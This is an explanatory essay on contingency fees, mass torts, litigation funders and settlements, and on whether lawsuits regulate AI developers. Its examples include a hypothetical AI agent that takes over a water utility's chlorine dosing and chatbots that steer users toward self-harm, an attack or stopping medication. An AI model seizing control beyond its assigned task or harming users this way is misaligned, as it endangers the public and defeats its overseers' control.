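# Litigation funders and contingency-fee law firms as regulators of AI developers

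## How American injury lawsuits are paid for, combined and settled

In the United States, someone who believes a company's product injured them usually enforces the law privately, by suing the company for money. Most lawyers who bring such suits work at plaintiff firms, which represent the people (and sometimes the governments) that sue. These firms usually charge a contingency fee, a share of the money recovered that the client owes only if the case wins or settles. In *Competition and Contingency Fees*, Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026) describe the liability system that this fee sustains as one of the country's chief sources of health and safety regulation. Plaintiff firms have recently begun to sue AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Character.AI that train and release AI models. How much these suits can regulate a developer depends a good deal on who pays for a case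 and who can end it.

### One claim, from first call to payment

Ruth Keller, an imaginary client, is a bookkeeper in Ohio. She asks a chatbot developed by a California company about the blood thinner she takes, and it answers that she can safely stop. Three weeks after stopping, she has a stroke. Her hospital bills and lost wages come to $200,000.

Keller calls a plaintiff firm, which costs her nothing, but her case may well end there. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite a recent survey in which lawyers turned away 53% of the injured people who approached them, compared with 22% in the late 1980s. A firm has good reason to be selective because it earns nothing if it loses. No judge reviews a firm's refusal, so if this one turns Keller down, she can only try another.

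If the firm takes her case, she signs an agreement that will probably give it a third of the recovery. That share has barely changed in decades, and it hardly varies with the kind of case or the quality of the lawyer. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar collect studies that put it at 34% in New York suits in 1957 and at 33% for most Wisconsin lawyers in the mid-1990s. Hyman, Black and Silver (2015), in *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice*, also found that one-third was the most common arrangement at 124 plaintiff firms, though the firms often took less when the recovery was small. Some firms charge more, such as a consortium of five that charged 40% in about 2,000 suits over the painkiller Vioxx. Contingency fees finance roughly 96% of American injury suits, according to an often-repeated figure from a 1993 paper.

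The fee buys more than legal work. The firm also acts as a bank, because it advances the expenses of the case, which can easily reach five or six figures, and as an insurer, because it normally absorbs those expenses if the case fails. (Some firms raise part of the money from funders, investors outside the case who expect a return from it.)

The American rule on costs makes the bargain possible. Under it, each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *To Fee or Not to Fee* (2019) gives the Supreme Court's two reasons for the rule. Fear of the other side's legal bill could unjustly discourage people with little money from suing, and arguments over the size of that bill would burden the courts. The agency's *Awards of Attorneys' Fees by Federal Courts and Federal Agencies* (2008) counted roughly two hundred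 exceptions in federal statutes, most of which Congress wrote to encourage private suits.

Under this rule, if Keller wins, the developer does not pay her lawyers, so their fee comes out of the money she recovers. If she loses, she does not have to pay the developer's lawyers, whose bill could exceed everything she owns. Her firm can therefore offer "no win, no fee" knowing that the most it can lose is the hours and expenses it chooses to put in. Under a loser-pays rule, Keller, her firm or an insurer would also risk having to pay the developer's legal bill.

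The firm now files a complaint and pays the filing fee. A complaint, as the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains, describes the injury, how the defendant caused it and what the plaintiff (the person suing) wants the court to do. It also needs a legal ground, and five come up again and again in suits against technology companies:

- Negligence: the company failed to take reasonable care, and that failure caused the injury.
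- Defective design: the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits.
- Failure to warn: the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately tell users about it.
- Consumer deception: the company misled people about what it was selling them.
- Public nuisance: the company unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares, such as public health.

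Keller's firm would plead negligence, defective design and failure to warn. It might add a deception claim if the developer had advertised reliable medical answers. Public nuisance is mostly a claim for governments.

She would ask for compensatory damages, which cover her $200,000 and add a sum for pain and suffering. She might also seek punitive damages, an extra amount meant to punish the company and deter others, which state law generally reserves for conduct worse than carelessness. Statutory damages would not be available for a stroke, but some privacy and copyright laws provide them. The legislature sets a sum per violation, and the plaintiff need not prove how much she lost. A company that broke a $1,000-per-violation law 50,000 times would face $50 million in damages.

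The developer will probably start with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw out the case because the law gives Keller no claim even if everything in her complaint is true. As a technology company, it may invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from many claims over content that other people supply, and the First Amendment, which protects speech. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a guide from a law firm that defends companies, predicts a fight over these immunities first and then, if the claim survives, a conventional product liability case. A claim can also be dismissed under the conventional rules. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because that state's product liability law requires a physical injury.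 Keller has a physical injury, but if her judge still dismissed the case, her firm would not be paid and she would owe nothing.

The next stage is discovery, the exchange of evidence. Keller's firm can demand the developer's safety tests and internal messages, and can question its engineers under oath. The developer can demand her medical records and chat history. Each side pays for its own lawyers and experts, so the plaintiff firm's spending rises at this stage. Causation will be the hardest thing to prove. Arnold & Porter note that a plaintiff has to show that a specific feature of the system caused a specific harm, and they expect defendants to point to pre-existing conditions and other explanations. Here, the developer could argue that a woman on blood thinners was already at some risk of a stroke. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge ends all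 or part of the case without a trial because no factual dispute requires one and the law clearly favours one side.

Only about one in a hundred federal civil cases ends in a trial. Researchers examined nearly 300,000 New York City cases and found that at least 85% settled, according to Legal Newsline's *New York contingency fee lawyers not offering discounts, study shows* (2025). A settlement is a contract in which Keller gives up her claim and the developer pays. Under the model ethics rule in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must follow the client's decision on whether to settle, however much of the lawyer's own money is at stake. A judge has to approve an individual settlement only in special situations, such as when the plaintiff is a child. The terms often stay secret, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists.

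If the parties cannot agree, a federal jury of six to twelve people decides whether Keller's account is more likely true than not. The verdict must normally be unanimous, and the losing side can appeal.

Suppose the developer settles for $900,000 and the firm has spent $90,000 on the case. If the firm takes its one-third fee before deducting expenses, it receives $300,000 plus its $90,000, and Keller receives $510,000. If it deducts expenses first, as New York agreements almost always require, the fee falls to $270,000 and she receives $540,000.

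The settlement could also contain conduct terms, which require the company to change what it does, for example by making the chatbot refuse to advise on stopping prescriptions. But a lawyer whose fee is a third of the money recovered earns nothing extra from a design change. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar describe critics' argument that the contingency fee therefore steers injury suits towards money, even when clients want something else.

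### When many people have the same complaint

Keller's losses are large enough to justify her own suit, but most grievances against a company with millions of users are too small. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* uses the example of a company that costs a million consumers $30 each. The former federal judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30," so without some other deterrent, a $30 million wrong would go unpunished.

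In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds the whole class, except for those who opt out where the rules allow it. A judge must first certify the class. This requires finding, among other things, that the class is too large for everyone to join individually (more than 40 members is generally enough), that its members share common questions, and that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the rest. Certification often decides the case in practice, because no lawyer can afford to continue without it, and a company facing a certified class may have such enormous potential liability that it pays to settle even a weak claim.

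The class lawyers run the case and typically pick the named plaintiffs, and the other members have no control over the lawyers. An appeals court quoted by the Congressional Research Service called this "an acute conflict of interest", because the lawyers care about their fees while the members care about the award. To protect the members, the law lets a class settlement take effect only if a judge finds it fair, reasonable and adequate after notice to the members and a hearing. The money then goes to the members, minus any fee the court awards the lawyers.

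Serious injuries rarely fit this model. If a chatbot harmed a thousand people, each would have had different conversations with it and a different medical history. Their claims would usually form a mass tort instead, in which courts handle many separate suits over the same product together without merging them. Each plaintiff must agree to settle and receives an individual sum, minus the lawyer's share. These settlements generally don't need court approval.

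To avoid repeating the same pretrial work thousands of times, courts put such suits into a coordinated proceeding before one judge. The federal version, multidistrict litigation, dates from a 1968 statute. According to the American Bar Association's *MDL vs. Class Action*, a panel of judges transfers cases from around the country to a single court for pretrial work, and any still unresolved return to their original courts for trial. California's counterpart, the JCCP, gathers cases from that state's own courts. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 68,914 actions over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder pending before one New Jersey judge on 3 August 2026.

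The plaintiff firms can't all manage 68,914 cases together, so the judge picks a few lead lawyers from among them. Burch argues in *Monopolies in Multidistrict Litigation* that this choice gives the lead lawyers total control of the combined claims and rich additional fees. Judges sometimes cap fees, as they did at 32% in the Vioxx proceeding and at 35% in one over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa. But Burch and Williams (2017) write in *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* that judges rarely scrutinise the settlements.

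The client's right to refuse is also weaker than it looks. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Judicial Review of Mass Tort Settlements* (2023) notes that many of these claims are not worth pursuing individually, and that lawyers often stop representing a client who rejects the group deal. Keller could lose her lawyer if she refused.

To agree on a settlement amount, both sides need some idea of what juries would do. They get it from bellwether trials, which are early trials of one or a few cases from the group. A bellwether verdict decides only that case, but it gives the lawyers evidence of how strong the other claims are and what range of amounts they might be worth. That evidence can mislead because, as Stanford Law School's *Bellwether Trials* explains, each side manoeuvres to have its own best cases tried first, and the local jury pool may not resemble juries elsewhere.

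A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue without an injured client. The suit is in the state's name, often under its consumer protection law, and typically seeks penalties and a court order that changes the company's conduct. The attorney general controls the suit and decides whether to settle, even when a private firm does much of the work as outside counsel. Penalties go to the state. Residents get money only if the judgment or settlement sets some aside for them, and they have no vote on the settlement. A judge must sign the settlement if the two sides want it to have the force of a court order, but generally reviews it less closely than a class settlement.

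Most leading Western AI developers are American, and few other countries give private lawyers as much room to sue them as the United States does. In England the loser usually pays both sides' lawyers. Since 2013, court rules have shielded most losing claimants in personal injury cases from paying the other side's lawyers, but people who sue over privacy or deceptive selling still run that risk. English law also allows opt-out collective actions only for competition claims, such as overcharging by a dominant company. A class representative first won such an action in late 2025, when a tribunal found against Apple over its app store, according to *Third-Party Litigation Funding in the U.S., UK, and EU* (Miller, Provance and Stride, 2026). English users with a complaint about a chatbot's safety would have to sue alone or join a group claim by name.

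## What it means to say that lawyers and funders regulate an industry

Ruth Keller, the imaginary client who had a stroke after following a chatbot's advice, wants money for an injury that has already happened. Anyone who calls her lawyers regulators is claiming that suits like hers also determine how developers must treat people they have not yet harmed. In the strict sense, regulation by litigation means that a lawsuit or settlement sets a rule of conduct that binds a company or industry in the future.

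### A rule for the future

Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2008), in *Regulation by Litigation*, base their case against the practice on this forward-looking element. They accept that a company may behave better after paying damages, to avoid paying again, but they see three ways in which a regulation still differs from damages. It also covers companies that had nothing to do with the dispute, it applies whatever a company did before, and it can forbid something that used to be legal. Damages fall on the company that lost the case, and only for past conduct that breached a duty the law already recognised.

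Keller's $900,000 settlement is compensation on all three counts. A conduct term limiting what the chatbot may tell users about prescriptions would be a rule, although it would bind only one company. Morriss and colleagues would probably not call it regulation, because they think a rule has to reach almost the whole industry to prevent companies outside the deal from undercutting those that signed it. That condition seems too strict for chatbots, because a rule binding only one of the largest developers would still govern a great many conversations. But the worry about competitors is sound, and Meta evidently shares it.

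Meta's August 2026 settlement with some four dozen states, which claimed that Facebook and Instagram harm minors, is a clear example of regulation by litigation. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert 2026) describes ten years of conduct terms, including a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and a default overnight block. Meta could pay more than $17 billion, but it is holding back about $5.3 billion of that until Google and TikTok, which were not parties to the case, adopt similar limits and pay into the fund. The states therefore stand to gain billions by pressing Meta's rivals to accept the same rules.

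Many other suits enforce rules that a legislature already wrote. Farhang (2010), in *The Litigation State*, reports that private parties brought 97% of the 1.65 million suits enforcing federal laws over a decade. He argues that Congress deliberately encourages these suits, partly because it does not trust a hostile president to enforce its laws through the agencies. His later article *Legislating for Litigation* gives the example of the job discrimination provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which denied officials the power to issue binding orders and relied on lawsuits instead. A lawyer who wins such a case applies Congress's rule rather than making a new one. This distinction is less clear when a statute is vague. A state law against "unfair" business practices contains nothing about overnight blocks for teenagers, so the people who negotiated Meta's settlement decided most of the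 rules in it themselves.

An agency normally makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking comments and revising it, and anyone dissatisfied can then challenge the rule in court. The two sides in a lawsuit can agree on equally detailed requirements in private. A judge may have to approve the agreement, but Morriss and colleagues argue that courts examine settlements less closely than contested cases, partly because nobody in the courtroom has a reason to criticise the terms.

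A plaintiff firm that negotiates such terms can fairly be called a regulator, even if an attorney general or a judge also has to agree. The case for calling a funder one is weaker, because unless it has a say in the settlement, it regulates only by deciding which cases get enough money to continue.

### Three hard examples

Economists often use a much wider definition. Posner (2009), in *Regulation (Agencies) Versus Litigation (Courts)*, explains that economic analysis treats the whole law of injuries as regulation by judges, because the threat of liability deters. On that view, almost anything a company does with lawsuits in mind counts as regulation. The narrower definition excludes much of this, which seems better called deterrence.

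A settlement in which a company pays a fixed sum but promises nothing about its future conduct is not regulation by litigation. Texas's 2025 privacy settlement with Google was much like this. If a practice earns a company $3 billion and the company expects to pay $1 billion for it, the company can carry on. But a payment can work as a rule when the amount depends on future conduct. The 1998 tobacco settlement tied the companies' payments to their later cigarette sales, which is why Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, regard it as a tax.

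A change that a developer makes soon after being sued is harder to classify. Suppose Keller files her complaint on Monday and by Friday the chatbot refuses to discuss stopping prescriptions. Her suit may well be the cause, but the developer might also have been planning the change for months. No court has ordered the change, and the developer could reverse it once the case is over. It becomes regulation by litigation only if a judgment or settlement later makes it compulsory.

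When a company withholds a feature for fear of lawsuits, the effect is even harder to observe, but there is some evidence that this happens. At a conference in 2000, published as the Manhattan Institute's *Regulation Through Litigation*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi described data in which low and moderate liability costs went with more patents and new products, while extreme costs shut down innovation. He said that in the 1980s drug companies stopped innovating in anything related to contraception or birth. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, suspects that uncertainty about liability may now make it rational for health care companies to avoid AI tools in some settings. This is deterrence, since no suit has set a rule for the missing product. It is not obviously a benefit, because the product might have prevented more injuries than it caused.

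### The dispute over legitimacy

Viscusi is also one of the best-known critics of binding rules made through lawsuits. *Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi 2002), a collection of case studies on cigarettes, guns, lead paint and other products, argues that lawsuits increasingly serve to put financial pressure on companies to accept negotiated policies. The public has less say in these policies than in government regulations, and nobody in the negotiations explicitly represents citizens. The contributors want more public scrutiny of what the lawyers earn, and they want governments that sue to hire lawyers through competitive bidding.

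Morriss and colleagues go further and see no public benefit, because a legislature or agency could have imposed any term in a settlement. They argue that litigation appeals to lawyers and officials because it gives them powers they otherwise lack. No attorney general has authority to tax cigarettes, for example. They criticize private lawyers even more harshly, because those lawyers have no reason to consider a defendant's employees and customers. A state that hires such lawyers for a contingency fee also risks corruption. James Wootton of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned at the 2000 conference that attorneys general could use these contracts to reward political donors.

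Critics also doubt that courts know enough to regulate an industry. Judges rarely have training in the industry before them, and they see one dispute at a time, through evidence that the two sides chose. Juries may do worse than judges. Viscusi gave about 500 mock jurors cases modelled on suits against Ford and General Motors, in which the companies had weighed the cost of a safety feature against its benefits. The jurors were harder on companies that had done this analysis than on companies that had done none. If real juries behave the same way, a developer that studied a risk and then accepted it could fare worse than one that never studied it.

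Defenders reply that agencies often know too little as well. Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that when manufacturers conceal what they know about a danger, lawsuits are sometimes the only way to encourage safety. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Omniscient Agency Myth* adds that officials can address only what they already know about, and that manufacturers often have better information. These points strongly support using lawsuits to uncover information, but they less clearly support letting the lawyers who uncover it write the rules.

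Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge who spoke at the same conference as Viscusi, preferred lawsuits for a different reason. He thought agency capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, mattered less than obsolescence. He said regulations are always out of date, so it is better to make companies pay for the injuries they cause and let them work out the precautions. But this argument supports lawsuits only as a deterrent, because a daily time limit that lawyers negotiate for the next ten years can go out of date just as an agency's rule can.

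With AI, the more pressing problem is that there may be no agency to capture. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November that Congress had stopped short of regulating the technology and that President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. That weakens the argument that ordinary rulemaking could achieve whatever a settlement can, though the critics could answer that a legislature's decision not to act is still a decision. A new agency would not satisfy everyone either. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), objects that AI companies are themselves asking for their own regulator, along with a federal law that would override state laws.

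Farhang has the best evidence against the complaint about democracy. He examined significant federal regulatory laws passed between 1947 and 2008 and found that Congress wrote about twice as much policy detail into the parts that relied heavily on lawsuits, and gave those parts more than twice as much attention in hearings. Legislators seem to know that courts are hard to supervise, so they decide more of the policy themselves. This finding is most reassuring when a suit rests on a detailed statute, but Keller's claims of negligence and defective design rest largely on law that judges developed long before chatbots existed. Legislatures can override that law, but they did not choose to apply it to AI the way Congress chose to let workers sue over discrimination.

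### The claim as four premises

Even someone who accepts lawsuits as a legitimate way to make rules could doubt that they make AI safer. The case that they do rests on four premises:

1. Expected profit selects the cases.
2. The cases create pressure that a company cannot ignore.
3. Companies change their conduct in response.
4. The changes reduce the harms that matter.

Some cases fail at each step. If seven in ten cases created real pressure, seven in ten of those changed a company's conduct, and seven in ten of those changes reduced a serious harm, only about a third of all cases would have that effect.

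If profit selects the cases, plaintiff firms should turn down cases about serious wrongs that would bring in little money, accept milder ones with large damages, and move quickly into any field where someone has just won. Asbestos firms fit this pattern. According to Morriss and colleagues, they supplied the main lawyers for the states' tobacco suits, and some later invested in claims over silica dust. Suits with no prospect of a fee would count against the premise. Swenson reports that on 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would yield no money from which a lawyer could take a percentage. One such suit proves only that profit does not select every case, so it matters how many others there are and whether any succeed.

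The best sign of pressure is a company that settles a case it expected to win. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency sued every American maker of heavy-duty diesel engines over software that kept emissions low in laboratory tests and favoured fuel economy on the road. All of them settled, although Morriss and colleagues write that they thought they had a good chance of winning in court. The agency was also refusing to certify the next year's engines if they used the software, so a company that kept litigating while its competitors settled would have lost the American market.

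Private firms can't withhold a licence, so they have to create pressure through the number and size of their claims. Morriss and colleagues think this rarely works. By their account, asbestos suits became regulation only once they began to bankrupt otherwise healthy companies. Even then, the firms seem to have gained more control over how companies paid claims than over how they made products. The silica suits never reached that point. In one large group of them, a judge learned that twelve doctors had diagnosed about 9,000 plaintiffs.

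Pressure would also be weak if a company could outlast its opponents or easily afford to pay them. Wilf-Townsend notes that the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and that the case was still nowhere near a resolution in May 2026, after more than 1,300 docket entries. A fixed sum also becomes easier to pay as a company grows. By his figures, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equalled more than four months of revenue at its mid-2025 rate, but only about four weeks at its March 2026 rate.

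A change that follows a suit does not by itself show that the company was responding to the suit, since developers alter their products all the time. Conduct terms are better evidence, as are internal messages that cite the suit as the reason. It would also help if companies facing suits made changes that similar companies did not. The premise that suits change companies' conduct fails if companies pay and carry on as before, or give up only what they can easily spare. Cristina Tilley makes roughly this complaint about Meta in Jotwell's *In Praise of Pontification* (2026), objecting that the attorneys general let the company keep its "addictive algorithms".

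A real change can still fail to reduce harm. The diesel settlement required the companies to meet the 2004 emissions standards fifteen months early. Trucking firms distrusted the new engines, which cost more and burned more fuel, so they bought extra trucks before the deadline and fewer afterwards. Morriss and colleagues conclude that the suit left more dirty trucks on the road for years. That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because without the suit the trucks sold during those fifteen months could have had old engines too. The suit made things worse only to the extent that firms bought trucks early that they would otherwise have bought in 2004 or later.

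The same comparison between what happened and what would have happened anyway is needed for AI. This may be possible for common injuries, for example by checking whether harm to users falls after a chatbot changes, compared with similar chatbots that did not change. Nobody can count catastrophes that did not occur, so the evidence for those has to be indirect, such as whether a settlement requires better security or broader testing before release. In Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), the AI safety advocate Max Tegmark said that the chatbot suits could lead to required tests for specific harms, but he conceded that this would be narrower than the safety testing some people want. How lawyers choose cases may help explain the gap, because a disaster that has not happened yet has no injured client and no damages to share.

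## How a law firm decides which AI harms are worth suing over

Each case that a plaintiff firm takes for a contingency fee is an investment, and it may pay off years later or never. If expected profit selects the cases, a firm should accept a case when the fee it can expect, marked down for the wait, is larger than the cost. In symbols:

V = p × f × D / (1 + r)^T − C

- V is what the case is worth to the firm today. A firm that cares only about profit accepts the case if V is above zero.
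- p is the chance of recovering anything, through a settlement or a verdict.
- f is the firm's share of the recovery.
- D is the damages, meaning the amount the defendant will really pay if the claim succeeds.
- r is the yearly return the firm requires on money it has tied up.
- T is the number of years until payment.
- C is the cost of the case, including the lawyers' time, treated as if the firm paid it all at the start.

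Herbert Kritzer, a political scientist who studies contingency-fee practice, lists four risks these lawyers run: recovering nothing (p), recovering little (D), having to invest a lot (C) and having to wait (T).

Jay Edelson, whose firm brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, says in Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) that nobody can crunch the numbers on a new kind of case and that the decision comes down to instinct. Other firms do calculate returns. Dreyer, in *ChatGPT Lawsuits Open a Mass Tort Front*, a newsletter for injury lawyers, describes a management retreat where leaders of the firm Pond Lehocky compared how much each type of case would return over ten years per dollar reinvested. Slip-and-fall and similar claims against property owners paid out in about six months, while medical malpractice claims took about forty months. At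 a required return of 20% a year, a dollar in fees is worth 91 cents today if it arrives in six months and 54 cents if it arrives in forty.

### Three invented cases

The figures below are made up, but they are of a plausible size for a suit against a large developer.

| | One death | A thousand injuries | A near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery (p) | 0.3 | 0.3 | any |
| Fee share (f) | 0.35 | 0.35 | any |
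| Damages (D) | $20 million | $500 million (1,000 × $500,000) | $0 |
| Required return (r) | 20% | 20% | any |
| Years to payment (T) | 4 | 6 | any |
| Cost (C) | $1.5 million | $10 million | C |
| Value to the firm (V) | about −$0.5 million | about +$7.6 million | −C |

In the death case, a chatbot has encouraged a man to kill himself. The expected fee is 0.3 × 0.35 × $20 million, or $2.1 million. Four years' wait at 20% cuts that to about $1 million, which does not cover the $1.5 million cost, so the firm should decline. (Firms usually get their out-of-pocket expenses back when they win, which the formula ignores. Even if the whole $1.5 million were refundable, V would still be about −$0.3 million.)

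Each of the thousand injuries is a fortieth as costly as the death, and payment takes two years longer. But the same experts, internal documents and legal arguments serve every client, so the cost per claim drops from $1.5 million to $10,000. The expected fee of $52.5 million is worth $17.6 million today, so the firm should accept the cases.

In a hypothetical near miss, an AI agent doing routine work for a water utility gains control of the chlorine dosing, and an engineer stops it before anyone drinks the water. The agent could have poisoned a city, but nobody has an injury to sue over. With no damages to recover, the firm would earn nothing whatever its chance of winning or its fee percentage, and it would lose any money it spent on the case.

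The family of a man who killed himself is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had first led him toward a mass attack in Miami, which did not happen. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), written by a litigation partner, predicts that a completed attack would probably have led to a mass tort, class action or other combined litigation. The current case is about one death. The alleged plot might make a jury angrier and raise any punitive damages, but if the man had gone home unharmed, there would have been little to sue for, even if the chatbot had behaved the same way.

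### What the rule favours

The death case would break even if p rose from 30% to 44%, if D rose to about $30 million, or if the payment arrived in under two years instead of four. It would also break even with a 52% fee, but fees stay near a third whatever the risk. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar point out that, as a result, injured people with strong but risky and expensive claims are left without a lawyer.

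Whatever raises p therefore determines which harms get a lawyer. Written evidence probably matters most, and chatbots supply an unusual amount of it because they keep transcripts of their conversations. Morgan & Morgan's *ChatGPT Wrongful Death Lawsuits* tells families that chat histories, devices and account records may be critical. Someone who built a weapon with a model running on his own computer might leave no such record with the developer.

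A sympathetic victim also raises both p and D. Edelson asks whether an average person would care about the harm, and he imagines explaining it to a 70-year-old uncle. But damages also depend partly on the victim's lost earnings. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) reports that malpractice lawyers disproportionately reject women, children and the elderly for this reason. A teenager who dies has no salary to replace, so a suit over the death depends heavily on the family's grief and on punitive damages.

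D also depends on how much the defendant can pay. If the chatbot in the death case belonged to an uninsured start-up with $2 million in the bank, no one could collect more than $2 million, and V would fall to −$1.4 million for the same injury.

The number of similar claims can matter more than any of this. With costs fixed at $10 million, the group in the example becomes profitable at about 570 claims. Statutory damages, which grow with the number of violations, have a similar effect. Rafferty Domnick Cunningham & Yaffa's *AI Chatbot Injury and Wrongful Death Lawyers* shows a firm applying this logic. It seeks cases involving people who used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 13 May 2024 and 13 February 2026, and who then died by suicide or entered hospital after a psychiatric breakdown. The dates limit the cases to one model, so the firm can reuse proof of a design flaw. The hospital requirement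 sets a minimum for D, which excludes a user who spent six months in a delusion and lost his friends but never went to hospital.

Combining claims also means they can all fail together. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a constitutionally protected speech service rather than a product. Dreyer expects the consolidated ChatGPT suits in California to fail if the court agrees, because they all rest on product liability. If the thousand hypothetical claims also win or lose together, the expected gain of $7.6 million reflects a 70% chance of losing $10 million and a 30% chance of gaining about $49 million. A small firm could not survive that loss, so it would need partners or money from outside funders, who apply their own criteria.

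Delay also makes large groups of claims less valuable. Federal multidistrict cases last almost four times as long as the average civil case, according to research cited in *Harnessing Common Benefit Fees* (Engstrom and Venook, 2023). At a 20% annual discount rate, each extra year reduces the fee's present value by a sixth. But the thousand claims would still be worth bringing even if payment took nine years.

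### Do lawyers really choose this way?

The best numerical check of the formula comes from medical malpractice. Shepherd surveyed 259 lawyers who mainly represented malpractice plaintiffs and asked for the smallest damages they would accept at different odds of winning. The median answer was $250,000 for a 95% chance, $500,000 for a 51% chance and $1 million for a 25% chance. The expected recoveries are similar, at $238,000, $255,000 and $250,000. This fits the formula, under which halving p requires doubling D if nothing else changes.

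The thresholds are also about right given the lawyers' expenses. At the 35% fee these lawyers typically charged, the thresholds imply an expected fee of $83,000 to $89,000. That falls between their average expenses for a case that settled ($58,000) and for one they won before a jury ($97,000).

These were round-number answers about hypothetical cases from lawyers who chose to reply, so they probably overstate the fit a little. In one clear departure from the rule, about 19% said they would never take a case with a 25% chance of success, however large the damages. A lawyer seeking only profit would take such a case if the damages were large enough.

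More than three-quarters of the malpractice lawyers rejected over 90% of the cases they screened, most often because the damages were too small. ProPublica quotes a Pennsylvania lawyer who said, "I turn down clearly meritorious cases all the time". Lawyers accept far more cases in ordinary injury work. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Think you know lawyers?* describes a survey in which contingency-fee lawyers accepted an average of 46% of the people who contacted them and usually refused the others because they had no valid claim. Lawyers seem to turn down good cases for financial reasons mainly when the cases are expensive to prove. Suits against AI developers need experts in fields such as software design and psychiatry, so they are likely to resemble malpractice suits more than car accident suits.

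Ruth Keller, whose imaginary case settled for $900,000 after $90,000 in expenses, would have struggled to find a lawyer under this rule. If her firm had put her chances at 30%, its expected one-third fee would have been $90,000 before any discount for delay. That would only have matched the expenses, leaving nothing for its lawyers' time. Another firm might still have taken her case, because firms' estimates differ. Pond Lehocky, for example, makes more than $1 million a year from cases that two other firms have already turned down.

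### Where the lawyer and the client want different things

The formula includes the firm's share of the damages and all of its costs. The client would get most of any damages and usually pays none of the costs, so the client and the firm can disagree about what to do with the case.

Suppose that, partway through the death case, the developer offers $6 million. Refusing means a trial in two years with a 50% chance of winning $20 million, and another $1 million of work for the firm. The family would get $3.9 million by settling and an average of $6.5 million by going to trial. The firm would get $2.1 million by settling. Its average fee from a trial would be $3.5 million, which is worth $2.4 million today because of the two-year wait, and $1.4 million after subtracting the extra work. The firm should therefore want to settle, even though the family would do better to refuse if it can bear the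 risk. Many families can't, because losing would leave them with nothing. A firm with fifty cases can absorb a loss more easily, so sometimes the lawyer wants to go to trial when the family would rather settle.

The same logic applies to how much work a lawyer puts into a case. If $100,000 of extra expert work would add $200,000 to the expected recovery, the work is worth doing, but a lawyer on a 35% fee would receive only $70,000 of the increase, less than the work costs. There is little direct evidence that lawyers skimp, and it is old. In *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*, Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues found only one published empirical study of this conflict of interest, which covered sixty New York injury cases and appeared to support the concern. Calandrillo et al. (2024) nevertheless consider the conflict a more fundamental problem than windfall fees or frivolous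 suits.

*Rethinking the Class Action* (Coffee, 1987), the best-known account of these conflicts, argues that a class action lawyer is better described as an independent entrepreneur than as the client's agent. The lawyer often prepares the case before finding a plaintiff. One result is what Coffee calls unequal stakes. A company facing a $1 million loss would rationally spend up to $999,999 to avoid it, while a lawyer expecting a $300,000 fee would stop at $299,999. In the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, the defendants spent about $75 million, while the plaintiffs' lawyers struggled to raise $1.25 million. A developer that can keep raising the cost of a case can therefore make a sound claim unprofitable for the lawyer without answering it.

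Coffee also worried about "sweetheart" settlements, in which the lawyer accepts a low recovery for the class in return for a high fee. A straight percentage fee prevents the crudest version, since a low recovery means a low fee. But the trade is still possible when a judge sets the fee and gives credit for promised changes in the company's conduct. Coffee observed that lawyers in shareholder suits often settled for revised disclosures or new board procedures of little value, and he expected something similar in mass torts. AI safety promises would suit such a settlement, because "enhanced testing" sounds valuable but is hard to price, and a judge can't easily find out whether the developer was going to do the testing anyway.

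Burch argues that the lawyers who negotiate mass-tort settlements have found ways around each client's right to refuse. The defendant wants to end the whole litigation, and the lead lawyers want common-benefit fees, which pay them for work done for all the plaintiffs and have ranged from $4 million to over $356 million in a single proceeding. So the two sides write a deal that takes effect only if nearly all the plaintiffs accept, which gives every lawyer a reason to persuade reluctant clients. Public Citizen's *The role of repeat players in aggregated litigation* reports on a search of 22 years of public settlements of this kind. All of them had at least one term that helped the defendant close the litigation, and nearly all had a term that increased the lead lawyers' fees.

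Burch's most striking example is the litigation over Propulsid, a heartburn drug. Some 6,012 plaintiffs gave up their lawsuits to enter a settlement process run by physicians. It paid 37 of them a total of about $6.5 million, and the court awarded the lead lawyers more than $27 million. These figures alone aren't enough to tell whether the lawyers gave away good claims or had gathered thousands of bad ones. Burch says there are too few comparable cases to prove that lead lawyers accept less money for their clients in exchange for fees, but her point is that nobody is checking whether they do.

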